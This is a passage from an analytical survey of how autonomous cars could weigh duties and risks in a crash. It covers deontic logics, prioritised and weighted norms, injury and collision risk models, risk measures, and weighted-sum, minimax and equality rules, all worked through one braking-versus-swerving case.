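The ranking of worlds is easier to revise if the reasons for it are explicit. Johan van Benthem, Davide Grossi and Fenrong Liu's *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) derives the ranking from a set of statements about how things should be, some more important than others. One world is at least as good as a second if, for each statement that only the second satisfies, there is a more important one that only the first satisfies. Parent points out that if all the statements are equally important, the ranking depends only on how well each world conforms to them.

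Suppose the list for the worked case is "the pedestrian's risk is at most 0.10", then "the passenger's risk is at most 0.10". The swerve ranks first, braking second and the partial swerve last. Now suppose a regulator adds a rule that nobody's risk may exceed 0.15. Only the partial swerve satisfies this rule, so it ranks first if the rule goes at the top of the list, but the swerve still ranks first if the rule goes at the bottom. The regulator would therefore have to specify the rule's place in the list as well as its content.

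Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu distinguish a change in the ranked list of duties from a change in information. If the car detects a lorry in the oncoming lane, it rules out some possible worlds but keeps the same list. A change in the law alters only the list. An assessor investigating a crash needs the same distinction, because the fault may lie in how the car judged the scene or in its priorities.

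### Adding up weighted violations

Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a whole-number weight and look for the decision that minimises the total weight of the norms it breaks. They start from a small part of Chellas's logic, so two norms can conflict without an explosion, and add conditional norms and beliefs. The word "doxastic" in their title refers to the beliefs.

Their main example is a car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. If the car knows that a cyclist is there, it should stay put, since this violates only the norm with the lower weight. If it knows that there is no cyclist, it should move right. If it doesn't know, the method assumes the worst case, so the car stays put.

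Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averaging over the possible situations because these need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to weight them equally, but a planner often has an estimate of each one's probability. If the chance of a cyclist is 1%, moving right has an expected penalty of 0.02, while staying put has a guaranteed penalty of 1. A worst-case rule would still keep the car in the ambulance's way.

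They also consider norms that refer to the car's beliefs. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule out a cyclist. The two norms never apply together, so neither needs priority. However, sensors rarely rule anything out completely, so a designer would have to choose how low the probability of a cyclist must be to count as ruling one out.

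In the worked case, breaking the passenger's limit carries a penalty of 1 and breaking the pedestrian's limit a penalty of 2. The table gives the total penalties for three definitions of "safe".

| Manoeuvre | Cost if "safe" means at most 0.15 | At most 0.13 | At most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial swerve | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With the limit at 0.10, the partial swerve gets a penalty of 3 because it breaks both limits, and the swerve ranks first. Yet the partial swerve breaks both limits only narrowly, and by less in total than the swerve breaks one. The partial swerve ranks last whatever positive weights are chosen, because its penalty is the sum of the two weights, which always exceeds either one alone.

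The swerve's penalty also stays at 1 if there is a river behind the wall and the passenger's risk is 0.90. A designer could add a norm, with weight 4, that nobody's risk may exceed 0.50. The swerve into the river would then have a penalty of 5, and the car would brake instead, which has a penalty of 2. Adding more limits approximates a penalty that rises with risk, but only in steps, and the designer has to choose where each step falls and how large it is.

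### Deriving a car's duties from its values

Dominance Act Utilitarianism, another of Horty's logics, derives duties from the values of outcomes, whereas the systems above start with duties and then order or weight them. It represents the future as a branching tree. Each complete branch, or history, has a value, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, and the agent ought to ensure a result if every optimal action guarantees it.

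This logic is based on the ranking of actions described in the previous section, and that ranking leaves all three manoeuvres in the worked case unranked. All three are therefore optimal, and the car's only duties are to do what they have in common. The car brakes in all three, so it ought to brake, but it has no duty about where to steer.

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. RSS is designed to prevent all accidents if every car follows it, while still letting cars drive assertively. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and not taking right of way that others haven't given.

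One natural translation of the right-of-way rule into logic would give a car sliding through a junction on a wet road a duty to make everyone else give way to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this with a duty not to proceed without right of way. They left out two rules as too vague to formalise. One of these, the closest to the worked case, requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Swerving avoids the pedestrian but hits the wall, so the rule as written doesn't require the car to swerve.

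Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's strongest criticism of RSS concerns accidents between other cars. RSS makes a self-driving car responsible only for collisions that involve it. But a car that brakes repeatedly for no reason can cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car may then hit that driver's car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing a car to refrain from refraining from such behaviour. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so RSS would allow a car to help bring about the accident deliberately. This conclusion depends on how they translate RSS into the logic. A defender of RSS could reply that it allocates blame for collisions and doesn't grant permission for everything else. Even so, the braking example seems to reveal a gap in the rules.

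Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote software that checks whether a model of a car has a given duty, and tried it on a controller for joining and leaving a motorway. In one version of the model, yielding had a high value and the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. They then changed the values so that not yielding was also optimal. The duty disappeared, and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. A designer could use such a tool to find out which duties follow from a set of values, but not whether the values are good, because the duties change along with them.

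Because the logic derives duties afresh at each moment, they can change as the car moves. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) gives the example of a car behind a slower one. It does better to stay in its lane than to overtake and risk a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it should then leave the opposite lane rather than stay in it, and this change needs no separate rule. The 2021 paper proves, however, that duties don't always carry over from one moment to the next as people would expect. If a car ought to make something true at the next moment but acts badly in between, it may no longer have that duty when the moment comes.

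Later work added probabilities. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) compare actions by their expected value and consider learned policies, which prescribe an action for every state. If each serious injury in the worked case counts as −1, the swerve has an expected value of −0.22, the partial swerve −0.27 and braking −0.31, so the car ought to swerve. Valuing the outcomes differently could make a different manoeuvre obligatory.

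Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital and moves as intended only 70% of the time. It loses a point for each step and gains 10 at the hospital, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route. A designer who wants the drone to keep away from a playground could change the rewards until it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead give it an explicit duty, such as avoiding the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, and adjust the policy to meet that duty. This makes the trade-off much easier to inspect. However, the example puts a duty to bystanders ahead of the mission, which is easier than choosing between two people whom the agent has a duty to protect.

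Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed another method for finding a good policy under such a duty. It starts with a policy that meets the duty and improves it one state at a time without breaking the duty. It stops when no single change can improve the policy, though a better one may exist. They tested the method on two models, one with four states and one with six, which are both far simpler than a street. Adding random exploration helped it avoid getting stuck on mediocre policies, but on the harder task in the larger model, even the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

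Makarova and Abbas note that they don't yet deal with conflicts between norms. In the worked case, such a method could not start if the duty was to keep both people's risks at or below 0.10, because no available manoeuvre does so.

### Wright's case for leaving conflicts to lawmakers

Drawing on Kant's philosophy of law, Wright objects to any logic that works around conflicts between legal duties. People who sincerely try to act well will still disagree about their rights, and nobody is entitled to impose their view on the others. They need a public authority to settle these disputes, and the laws it enforces must be consistent. However carefully a manufacturer decides to give passengers a weight of 1 and pedestrians a weight of 2, it has made a private judgement about other people's rights.

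Wright accepts that actual laws conflict. For example, one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs and another might forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Conflict-tolerant logics allow both duties to hold and limit what can be inferred from them. Wright thinks this is the wrong response, because a conflict is a reason to change the law or decide which part of it prevails.

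Wright's own system uses default rules, written in answer set programming. Each answer set is a consistent set of conclusions, with a list of the rules set aside to reach them. In one example, the law requires punishing killers and forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. The program first finds three answer sets: one where the minor is punished, one where the minor isn't, and one where both rules are set aside and nothing is decided. Adding a rule that requires a decision eliminates the third. Someone with authority must then choose between the other two and write the exception into the law. In another example, Wright adds the established exception for self-defence to the rule against murder, and only one answer set remains.

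For the car, at a threshold of 0.10, such a program would return one answer set that overrides the passenger rule and another that overrides the pedestrian rule. A developer could run it on thousands of simulated emergencies before release and send the unresolved ones to a regulator. This division of labour is attractive, especially for conflicts that come up often. It helps less in an emergency that nobody simulated, because the car will do something in the next second whether or not the regulator has ruled. The developer therefore needs a fallback rule, which itself gives one duty priority over the other.

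Wright and Horty also disagree less than they seem to. Wright allows a court to resolve a conflict by announcing an explicit rule of priority, and a programmer could write that rule into a system of prioritised defaults. Wright objects to manufacturers inventing the priority themselves.

### What remains of the objection

Deontic logic can represent the problem because it can express changing priorities. Horty's defaults can derive these priorities from the facts, and van Benthem, Grossi and Liu's priority lists can change when the norms do. A critic could still raise three more specific objections.

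One question is where the priorities come from. Horty's system needs rules about which duty prevails, Engesser and Ciabattoni's needs weights, and Dominance Act Utilitarianism needs the value of each history. In these systems, only specificity and recency can set priorities without a direct judgement about whose safety matters more, and neither gives a sensible answer in the worked case.

Most of these logics also have trouble with degrees of risk because, like standard deontic logic (SDL), they need a cut-off for "safe". This is why the partial swerve lost under every choice of weights. The probabilistic version of Horty's logic avoids the cut-off by averaging the values of outcomes, but then the averaging ranks the manoeuvres, and the logic only derives duties from that ranking.

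The complaint about speed is weaker, at least for choosing a manoeuvre. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that, under certain conditions, their problem can be converted efficiently into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with mature software. They have not yet implemented the conversion or measured its speed. A planner with 500 candidate trajectories and 20 norms could also check every trajectory against every norm, which takes 10,000 checks. That is very little work for a computer once it has the risk figures.

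Proving something about every situation the car might meet is much harder. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2021 method, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the length of the duty's formula and, for conditional duties, also with the number of steps ahead the condition covers. With four possible continuations at each step, ten steps give about a million histories. Developers can run such checks before release, when they have hours or days to do so.

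## Estimating the risk to each person

Both the logics that rank duties and the optimisation methods that engineers use need each person's risk as an input. In the worked case a table supplies the risks, but a real car has to estimate them for every candidate trajectory. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) explains how the planner he built with Poszler and Lienkamp makes these estimates. The planner predicts where everyone else will move, calculates the probability that each trajectory leads to a collision, estimates how much harm the collision would do to each person, and multiplies the two.

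### From prediction to collision probability

Geisslinger's prediction software is a neural network that takes in a map and up to two seconds of past positions for a road user and the others nearby. For each tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the road user's most likely position and a two-dimensional normal distribution (a bell curve spread over a surface) around it. The planner looks two seconds ahead, because longer horizons took more computing time without clearly improving the driving. The collision probability at a given moment is the share of the distribution that falls inside the area the car will occupy then.

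Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian if the pedestrian's centre is within 1.2 metres of the car's centre line as it passes. The pedestrian's most likely position is 1.7 metres from that line. The collision probability is 31% if the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 16% if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. For a pedestrian whose most likely position is on the centre line, the effect is reversed, and the probabilities are 77% and 98% respectively. Poor sensor data therefore makes a planner overestimate the danger to people beside the car's path and underestimate the danger to people in it.

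A normal distribution also has no edges, so when a van drives beside a building, part of the distribution lies inside the building and too little is left on the road. Geisslinger acknowledges that this leads the planner to underestimate collision probabilities. If a fifth of the distribution were inside the building, every probability on the road should be a quarter higher. One alternative is sampling, which Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) use in a test car in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*. Their software draws many possible positions for a pedestrian and calculates the share in which the car would hit the pedestrian. This works with a distribution of any shape, including one that stops at a wall.

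### The harm model

Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm from 0 to 1, as the probability of an injury of grade 3 or above on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades people by their worst injury. Grade 3 is "serious". The model first calculates how much the collision changes each party's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

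Here m is mass, v is speed before the collision, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one party relative to the other. The fraction divides this speed between them, so the lighter party gets the larger change. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, then converts the change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records from the Crash Report Sampling System, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The term c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact.

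When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) strikes a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s. The car and its passenger slow by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s. The pedestrian's change in speed is 20 times the passenger's, and the pedestrian has no seat belt or bodywork for protection.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2025) provides a more recent curve for the harm a collision causes, based on 202 crashes. At 36 km/h, its formula gives an adult of average age about a 21% chance of a serious or fatal injury when hit by a car of typical height. With the 31% collision probability from the example above, the pedestrian's risk of such an injury is 0.31 × 0.21, or about 0.065.

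When a car hits a pedestrian, the model slightly overstates the passenger's risk. That risk should be almost nothing because the car barely slows down, but a logistic curve never reaches zero. Geisslinger expects this not to matter, reasoning that two objects whose speed doesn't change are both standing still, but a car that hits a pedestrian is moving.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left property damage out of their model and did not judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out age, sex and quality of life, in line with the German ethics commission's ban on classifying people by personal characteristics. In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side appeared worse than impacts on the other side only because the driver's seat is nearly always occupied. For fairness, they treated the two sides as equal so that the planner would not favour crashes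 on the front passenger's side.

Leaving out age makes the estimates much less accurate. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, an impact at 36 km/h gives a 20-year-old about a 12% chance of serious injury and an 80-year-old about 44%. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* finds that, in casualty records for 2019 to 2022, the odds of a severe injury were about 3.3 times as high for pedestrians over 75 as for children up to five. Age also affects the risk to a vehicle's occupants, as do sex, height, weight and body shape, according to earlier research cited in TRL's *Equitable Occupant Protection Report*.

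Suppose the pedestrian's risks in the worked case are those of someone of average age, and scale with age in the same proportions. A planner given the pedestrian's age and set to minimise the two people's total risk would then swerve for an 80-year-old and brake for a 20-year-old. Many people would welcome extra protection for the frail, but the same calculation gives the 20-year-old less protection because of her age, which the ethics commission wanted to rule out.

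### One number for each trajectory

A person's risk changes from moment to moment, but the planner needs a single number to compare trajectories. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value over the two seconds. If a cyclist's risk on a trajectory is 0.02, then 0.05, then 0.03, it is recorded as 0.05. Adding the values would give 0.10 and overstate the risk, because they are mostly chances of the same collision.

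However, the maximum does not reflect how long the danger lasts. A car that exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.01 for two seconds gets the same score as one that does so for a tenth of a second. The emergency-steering software instead adds up the risks over time. Tolksdorf and colleagues also do this in their comparison of planners, but give less weight to later moments. These sums reflect duration, but they are not probabilities, and they depend on how finely the software divides time.

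If people's injuries are independent, the chance that at least one person is injured is 1 minus the product of each person's chance of escaping injury. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines two vehicles' injury curves in this way because its safety criterion counts any event in which somebody suffers an injury of a given severity. In the worked case, the combined risk is 0.307 for braking and 0.216 for the swerve. These figures suit a regulator who wants to limit the total number of crashes with injuries, but they don't show who bears the risk.

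### Four measures of risk

Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected value, and a designer could choose a different measure. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes four:

- The expected value is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The worst case is the greatest harm that could occur, however unlikely it is.
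- Value at risk (VaR) at level 0.9 is the smallest figure that the harm has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.9 is the average harm in the worst 10% of outcomes.

Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian slowly but closely, with a 20% chance of a collision that does harm of 0.2, or faster and further away, with a 4% chance of a collision that does harm of 0.9.

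| Measure | Slow, close pass | Fast, wide pass | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.040 | 0.036 | Fast |
| Worst case | 0.20 | 0.90 | Slow |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0 | Fast |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Slow |

VaR gives the fast pass a score of zero because the car has a 96% chance of missing the pedestrian, and VaR doesn't account for how bad the other 4% is. At level 0.97 the score would jump to 0.90. VaR can also rate a trajectory as harmless to each of two pedestrians but not to the pair. If each has an independent 6% chance of serious injury, VaR at 0.9 is zero for each, but it is above zero for the pair because the chance that at least one is injured is nearly 12%. CVaR avoids these faults, but it needs a good estimate of rare outcomes, for which there is the least data. The worst case is hard to use with normal distributions because they give every position some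 probability, which makes a collision the worst case of almost every trajectory.

The choice of risk measure can remove options from the worked case. If serious injury counts as 1 and anything less as 0, VaR at 0.9 is 1 for anyone whose risk is above 0.10, so it works like the earlier safety threshold. The partial swerve exceeds that threshold for both people and is no longer Pareto-optimal, so a planner would discard it before weighing one person's safety against the other's. CVaR at 0.9 has the same effect. Under the worst-case measure, all three manoeuvres score 1 for both people, so the planner cannot rank them. Only the expected value keeps all the differences in the original table.

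### Risk from another person's viewpoint

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a collision can pose different risks to the people involved, which they call asymmetric risk. One reason is severity, since a collision between a car and a truck is worse for the people in the car. Another is uncertainty about what the other party will do. A self-driving car overtaking through a driver's blind spot may have good information about the driver's path, while the driver knows almost nothing about the car's.

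They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for not taking severity or uncertainty into account. The criticism seems unfair about severity, because the harm model calculates a separate change in speed for each party and uses a different curve for unprotected people. It is right about uncertainty, because the planner uses only the car's predictions of what others will do, not their predictions of what the car will do.

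Tolksdorf and colleagues estimate another road user's view by assuming that this person expects, on average, the trajectory the car has planned. They add a spread around that trajectory, which is wider if the manoeuvre is hard to predict from where the person is. In their simulations, a car that averaged both viewpoints merged into a narrow gap when the spread was small and waited for a larger gap when the spread was wide.

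It is debatable whether the driver's uncertainty is a real risk. If the driver carries on as before, failing to see the car does not make an injury more likely. But a startled driver might brake or swerve, and frightening people is objectionable even if nobody gets hurt. Since the simulated road users never reacted, the simulations can't show how many injuries such surprises would cause.

The car's viewpoint also distorts comparisons of total risk. The planner adds up its passenger's risks from every vehicle nearby, but for the people in each of those vehicles it calculates only the risk of colliding with the car. If there are three other vehicles and each possible collision carries a risk of 0.01 to each side, the passenger's total is about 0.03 and each other person's appears to be 0.01. A planner that tried to equalise these totals would shift risk onto the other vehicles for no good reason.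 Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the two sides of each possible collision separately.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

A pedestrian's next move depends partly on what the car does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a pedestrian is more likely to cross if the car slows down near the crossing than if it speeds up. Geisslinger's network can't represent this, because its inputs are the map and past positions, so it predicts the same thing for every candidate trajectory. Wongpiromsarn instead gives each trajectory its own distribution of responses, which also depends on unknowns such as how attentive or aggressive other people are.

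A car's speed can affect both its chance of hitting a pedestrian and the harm it would cause. In an invented example, if the pedestrian crosses, a car that has slowed down has a 2% chance of hitting them, with harm of 0.10. A car that keeps its speed has a 5% chance, with harm of 0.40.

| Assumption about the pedestrian | Risk if the car slows | Risk if it keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of crossing either way | 0.0006 | 0.0060 |
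| 60% chance if the car slows, 5% if it doesn't | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

A planner that ignores the pedestrian's reactions would slow down, but one that predicts them correctly would keep its speed, because that makes the pedestrian afraid to cross. The better prediction leads to worse behaviour because the risk figure doesn't include the harm of being intimidated into waiting. A designer who wants realistic predictions therefore also needs a rule about yielding, or some other way to stop the planner from lowering its risk estimate by frightening people.

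### How accurate the estimates are

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and their co-authors tested pedestrian prediction on 40,930 recorded trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. When they added sensor noise similar to what they had measured in their test car, the average distance between the predicted and true final positions rose to as much as 6.48 metres, three times the error with clean data. Errors are smaller over the two-second horizon of Geisslinger's planner, but the noise increased errors by the largest proportion at short horizons.

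A second network, trained to withstand noise, was less accurate than the first on clean data over short and medium horizons. The car switches between the two according to how erratic its tracking is. If it has fewer than three observations of a pedestrian, it uses neither network and assumes the pedestrian is walking at a constant velocity. This would often happen in an emergency like the worked case, where someone steps out from behind an obstruction.

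Injury models are less complete than their smooth curves make them look. Monfort and Mueller found that pedestrians in the US face a given risk of injury at vehicle speeds 20% to 40% lower than in a recent German study, and they attribute this largely to taller vehicles. At 36 km/h, their formula gives a 38% chance of serious injury from a typical pickup, compared with 21% from a typical car. A summary from IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), says that a vehicle's weight matters little because even a small car is far heavier than a person.

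Weight also makes little difference to the pedestrian in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula. Adding a tonne to the 1,500 kg car raises the pedestrian's change in speed only from 9.5 to 9.7 m/s. But the formula has no term for the height of the vehicle's front, so a curve fitted to US crashes probably overstates the danger that a low European car poses to pedestrians. A planner using that curve would put too much risk on the car's passenger. In a tall pickup, the planner would probably put too little risk on the passenger.

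The change in speed also does not account for what happens after the impact. *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury* finds that head injuries depend mainly on how the pedestrian lands, and are worse if the head hits the ground first. The vehicle's speed, type and turning angle all affect the injuries. A straight manoeuvre and a turning one could therefore do quite different amounts of harm at the same impact speed.

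### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Geisslinger's risk model accounts for uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether they are there. It leaves out the risk to any pedestrian the car fails to detect. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 top methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children. Size is probably part of the reason, since children and undetected pedestrians both tended to take up less of the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect detection, also cites earlier evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often.

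These tests used individual images. A car takes many images a second and often has radar or laser scanners too, so it will eventually detect most people missed in a single image. Late detection is still dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second.

The injury data also cover children poorly. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16 because the effect of a vehicle's height depends on the pedestrian's height. Their curve is therefore a poor guide to how badly a car would injure a small child.

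Even if the car detects a child, a lower detection probability can change what it does. Suppose the planner in the worked case multiplies the pedestrian's risk by the probability that a pedestrian is there, and minimises the sum of the two people's risks. It swerves if that probability is above about 68% and brakes if it is lower. If the detector gave 75% for an adult and 60% for a child in the same place, the car would swerve to protect the adult but brake in its lane for the child, even though the harm model does not include age.

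## Weighing the risks in a single score

Once a planner has estimated everyone's risk on each trajectory, it has to choose one. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each person's risk by a weight and adds the results. The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. Geisslinger describes this as a well-established way for a planner to combine several goals. The method takes almost no computing time, and an assessor who knows the weights can check any decision with simple arithmetic.

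### The weighted sum in the worked case

With a weight of 1 for each person, "brake" scores 0.31, "partial swerve" 0.27 and "swerve" 0.22, so the car swerves. Because each weight is 1, each score is also the average number of serious injuries per emergency. In 100 such emergencies, a fleet that always braked would seriously injure about 31 people, and one that always swerved about 22. A designer who wants the fewest serious injuries, regardless of who suffers them, should use equal weights.

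Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice, so the designer can pick weights that add up to 1. If the passenger's share of the weight is w, then:

score = w × (passenger's risk) + (1 − w) × (pedestrian's risk)

| Passenger's share (w) | Brake | Swerve | Partial swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.228 | 0.065 | 0.138 | Swerve |
| 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.110 | 0.135 | Swerve |
| 0.60 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.134 | Brake |
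| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.155 | 0.133 | Brake |

Braking and swerving tie when 0.19w = 0.28(1 − w), which gives a w of just under 0.60. For the car to brake, the designer would have to count an injury to the passenger as about one and a half times as bad as the same injury to the pedestrian. Raising w from 0.59 to 0.60 switches the car from swerving to braking and increases the pedestrian's risk from 0.02 to 0.30, so a designer who can justify only approximate weights may be unable to justify the choice of manoeuvre.

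The partial swerve never gets the best score, whatever the weights. It scores better than the swerve only if w is above 0.63, and better than braking only if w is below 0.57, so it can't beat both at once. Yet it is Pareto-optimal, like the other two manoeuvres.

A graph shows why this happens. With the pedestrian's risk on the horizontal axis and the passenger's on the vertical axis, safer options lie towards the bottom left. All the points with a given score form a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. As this line slides towards the bottom left, the last option it touches is the one with the lowest score. The partial swerve has a risk of 0.14 for the pedestrian and 0.13 for the passenger. This is slightly above a line drawn from "brake" to "swerve", where the same risk for the pedestrian corresponds to a risk of about 0.119 for the passenger. The sliding line therefore passes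 the partial swerve before it reaches at least one of "brake" and "swerve", whatever the weights.

If a slightly softer traffic island reduced the passenger's risk in the partial swerve to 0.11, the point would lie below the line, and the car would choose the partial swerve for any w between about 0.57 and 0.62. Generating more candidate trajectories helps only if some of them also lie below the line. In an emergency they may not, because a car that turns only part of the way can hit an obstacle and still fail to clear the pedestrian.

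A defender of the weighted sum could say that it is right to reject the partial swerve, because choosing at random between braking and swerving would be better for the passenger and no worse for the pedestrian. If the car braked with a probability of 3/7 and swerved with a probability of 4/7, the pedestrian's risk before the draw would be 0.14, the same as in the partial swerve, but the passenger's would be 0.119 instead of 0.13. However, Geisslinger considered random choice as a principle for his planner and rejected it, because it would be hard to justify the car sometimes not following the trajectory it had rated best. That seems right, at least for a manufacturer that has to explain a crash to the injured person's family. But without lotteries, the designer has no good reason to use a method that can never choose a compromise like the partial swerve.

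### Minimising the largest risk or the difference

Two simple alternatives do select the partial swerve. A minimax rule selects the trajectory on which the highest risk to any one person is lowest. An equality rule selects the trajectory with the smallest difference between people's risks.

| Rule | Brake | Swerve | Partial swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Swerve |
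| Lowest maximum (minimax) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 | Partial swerve |
| Smallest difference (equality) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.01 | Partial swerve |

Both rules allow more injuries to get this result. Compared with the swerve, the partial swerve lowers the passenger's risk by 0.07 and raises the pedestrian's by 0.12, so it seriously injures about five more people in every 100 emergencies. Anyone who prefers it must think that how the risk is divided matters in itself, as well as the total.

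It is easy to construct a case where minimax looks bad. If the partial swerve's risks were 0.19 for each person, minimax would still select it, because 0.19 is less than the passenger's 0.20 in the full swerve. Compared with the full swerve, this would lower the passenger's risk by 0.01 but raise the pedestrian's by 0.17. The total risk would be 0.38, which is worse than braking.

The equality rule has a different fault. It can favour a trajectory that is worse for everyone. If a fourth manoeuvre gave both people a risk of 0.50, the difference would be zero and the rule would rank it above the other three. Minimax never ranks a trajectory above one that is safer for everyone, but it counts only the risk to the person in most danger. Unless the designer added a tie-break, it would rank braking as described equal to braking so clumsily that the passenger's risk rose to 0.25.

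### A planner that combines several principles

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built combines total risk, equality and protection of the worst-off, and adds a term for responsibility. An expert group of the European Commission had recommended managing risk by shared ethical principles, which Geisslinger and colleagues interpret as a reason not to rely on any single principle.

Before the planner scores a trajectory, it checks whether the car can physically follow it, whether it leads to a collision, and whether its risk stays within a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. These checks produce the validity levels mentioned earlier. If any trajectories are valid, the planner scores them by adding penalties for risk, poor comfort and poor mobility (progress towards the destination). If none are valid, it considers only risk.

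Geisslinger illustrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the benefit of returning to its target speed outweighs the added risk. With R_max at one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, without any rule about overtaking or safe distances. However, the planner could not assess the overtaking risk properly with a planning horizon of one second instead of two.

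A limit this low would not settle the worked case, because all three manoeuvres exceed it by a huge margin. It would only remove comfort and mobility from the score. The choice would then depend on the risk cost, which has four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

Here n is the number of road users and the w's are weights.

- J_B, the total-risk term, is the sum of everyone's risks divided by n. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle.
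- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- J_M, the worst-off term, is the greatest harm that anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision is. The planner raises it to a power of at least 1 to bring it to about the same size as the other terms.
- J_R, the responsibility term, multiplies each person's risk by a number r, from 0 up to but not including 1, for how far that person is responsible for the danger, and adds the results. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to the risk of someone who, for example, broke a traffic rule.

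The preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues misprints this formula. Its last term subtracts w_B J_B, which would cancel the total-risk term, but the text makes clear that it should subtract responsibility. Even with the symbol corrected, the formula would be wrong, because the preprint also leaves out the division by n. With two road users, a person with an r above 0.5 would then have a negative weight in the total, so putting that person in more danger would improve the planner's score. With ten road users, this would happen at any r above 0.1. Geisslinger's thesis includes the division and explains that the two weights are tied together to prevent this.

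### The combined score in the worked case

For his main simulations, Geisslinger set the weights at 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, which are averages from an online survey. If nobody in the worked case is held responsible, the total-risk and equality terms add up to 0.117 for braking, 0.080 for the swerve and 0.073 for the partial swerve. Even with its small weight, the equality term changes the choice from the swerve to the partial swerve. The score is still a weighted sum, but the weights apply to principles instead of to each person's risk. The equality term bends the lines of equal score, so the score can select an option that straight lines would miss.

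Calculating the worst-off term requires separate figures for harm and probability. Suppose that braking is certain to hit the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.30. The swerve has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian and the partial swerve 35%, both with a harm of 0.40, because steering uses up some of the grip that braking needs and the car would hit harder. These figures give the risks in the original table. The greatest harm is 0.30 for braking and 0.40 for the other two manoeuvres, so the term meant to protect the worst-off would, on its own, select braking, which has by far the highest risk for the pedestrian. Adding this term to the others, with a power of 1, brings the scores to 0.222, 0.220 and 0.213, and the partial swerve still wins narrowly.

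Combining principles can also lead the planner to choose an option that increases one person's risk without reducing anyone else's. Suppose the car can brake in a second way, which throws the passenger forward harder and raises the passenger's risk from 0.01 to 0.11 without helping the pedestrian. The average risk rises by 0.05, and the difference between the two people's risks falls by 0.10. If total risk and equality have equal weights, the planner chooses the second way of braking. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The survey weights avoid it, but the preprint's simulations gave all the principles equal weights.

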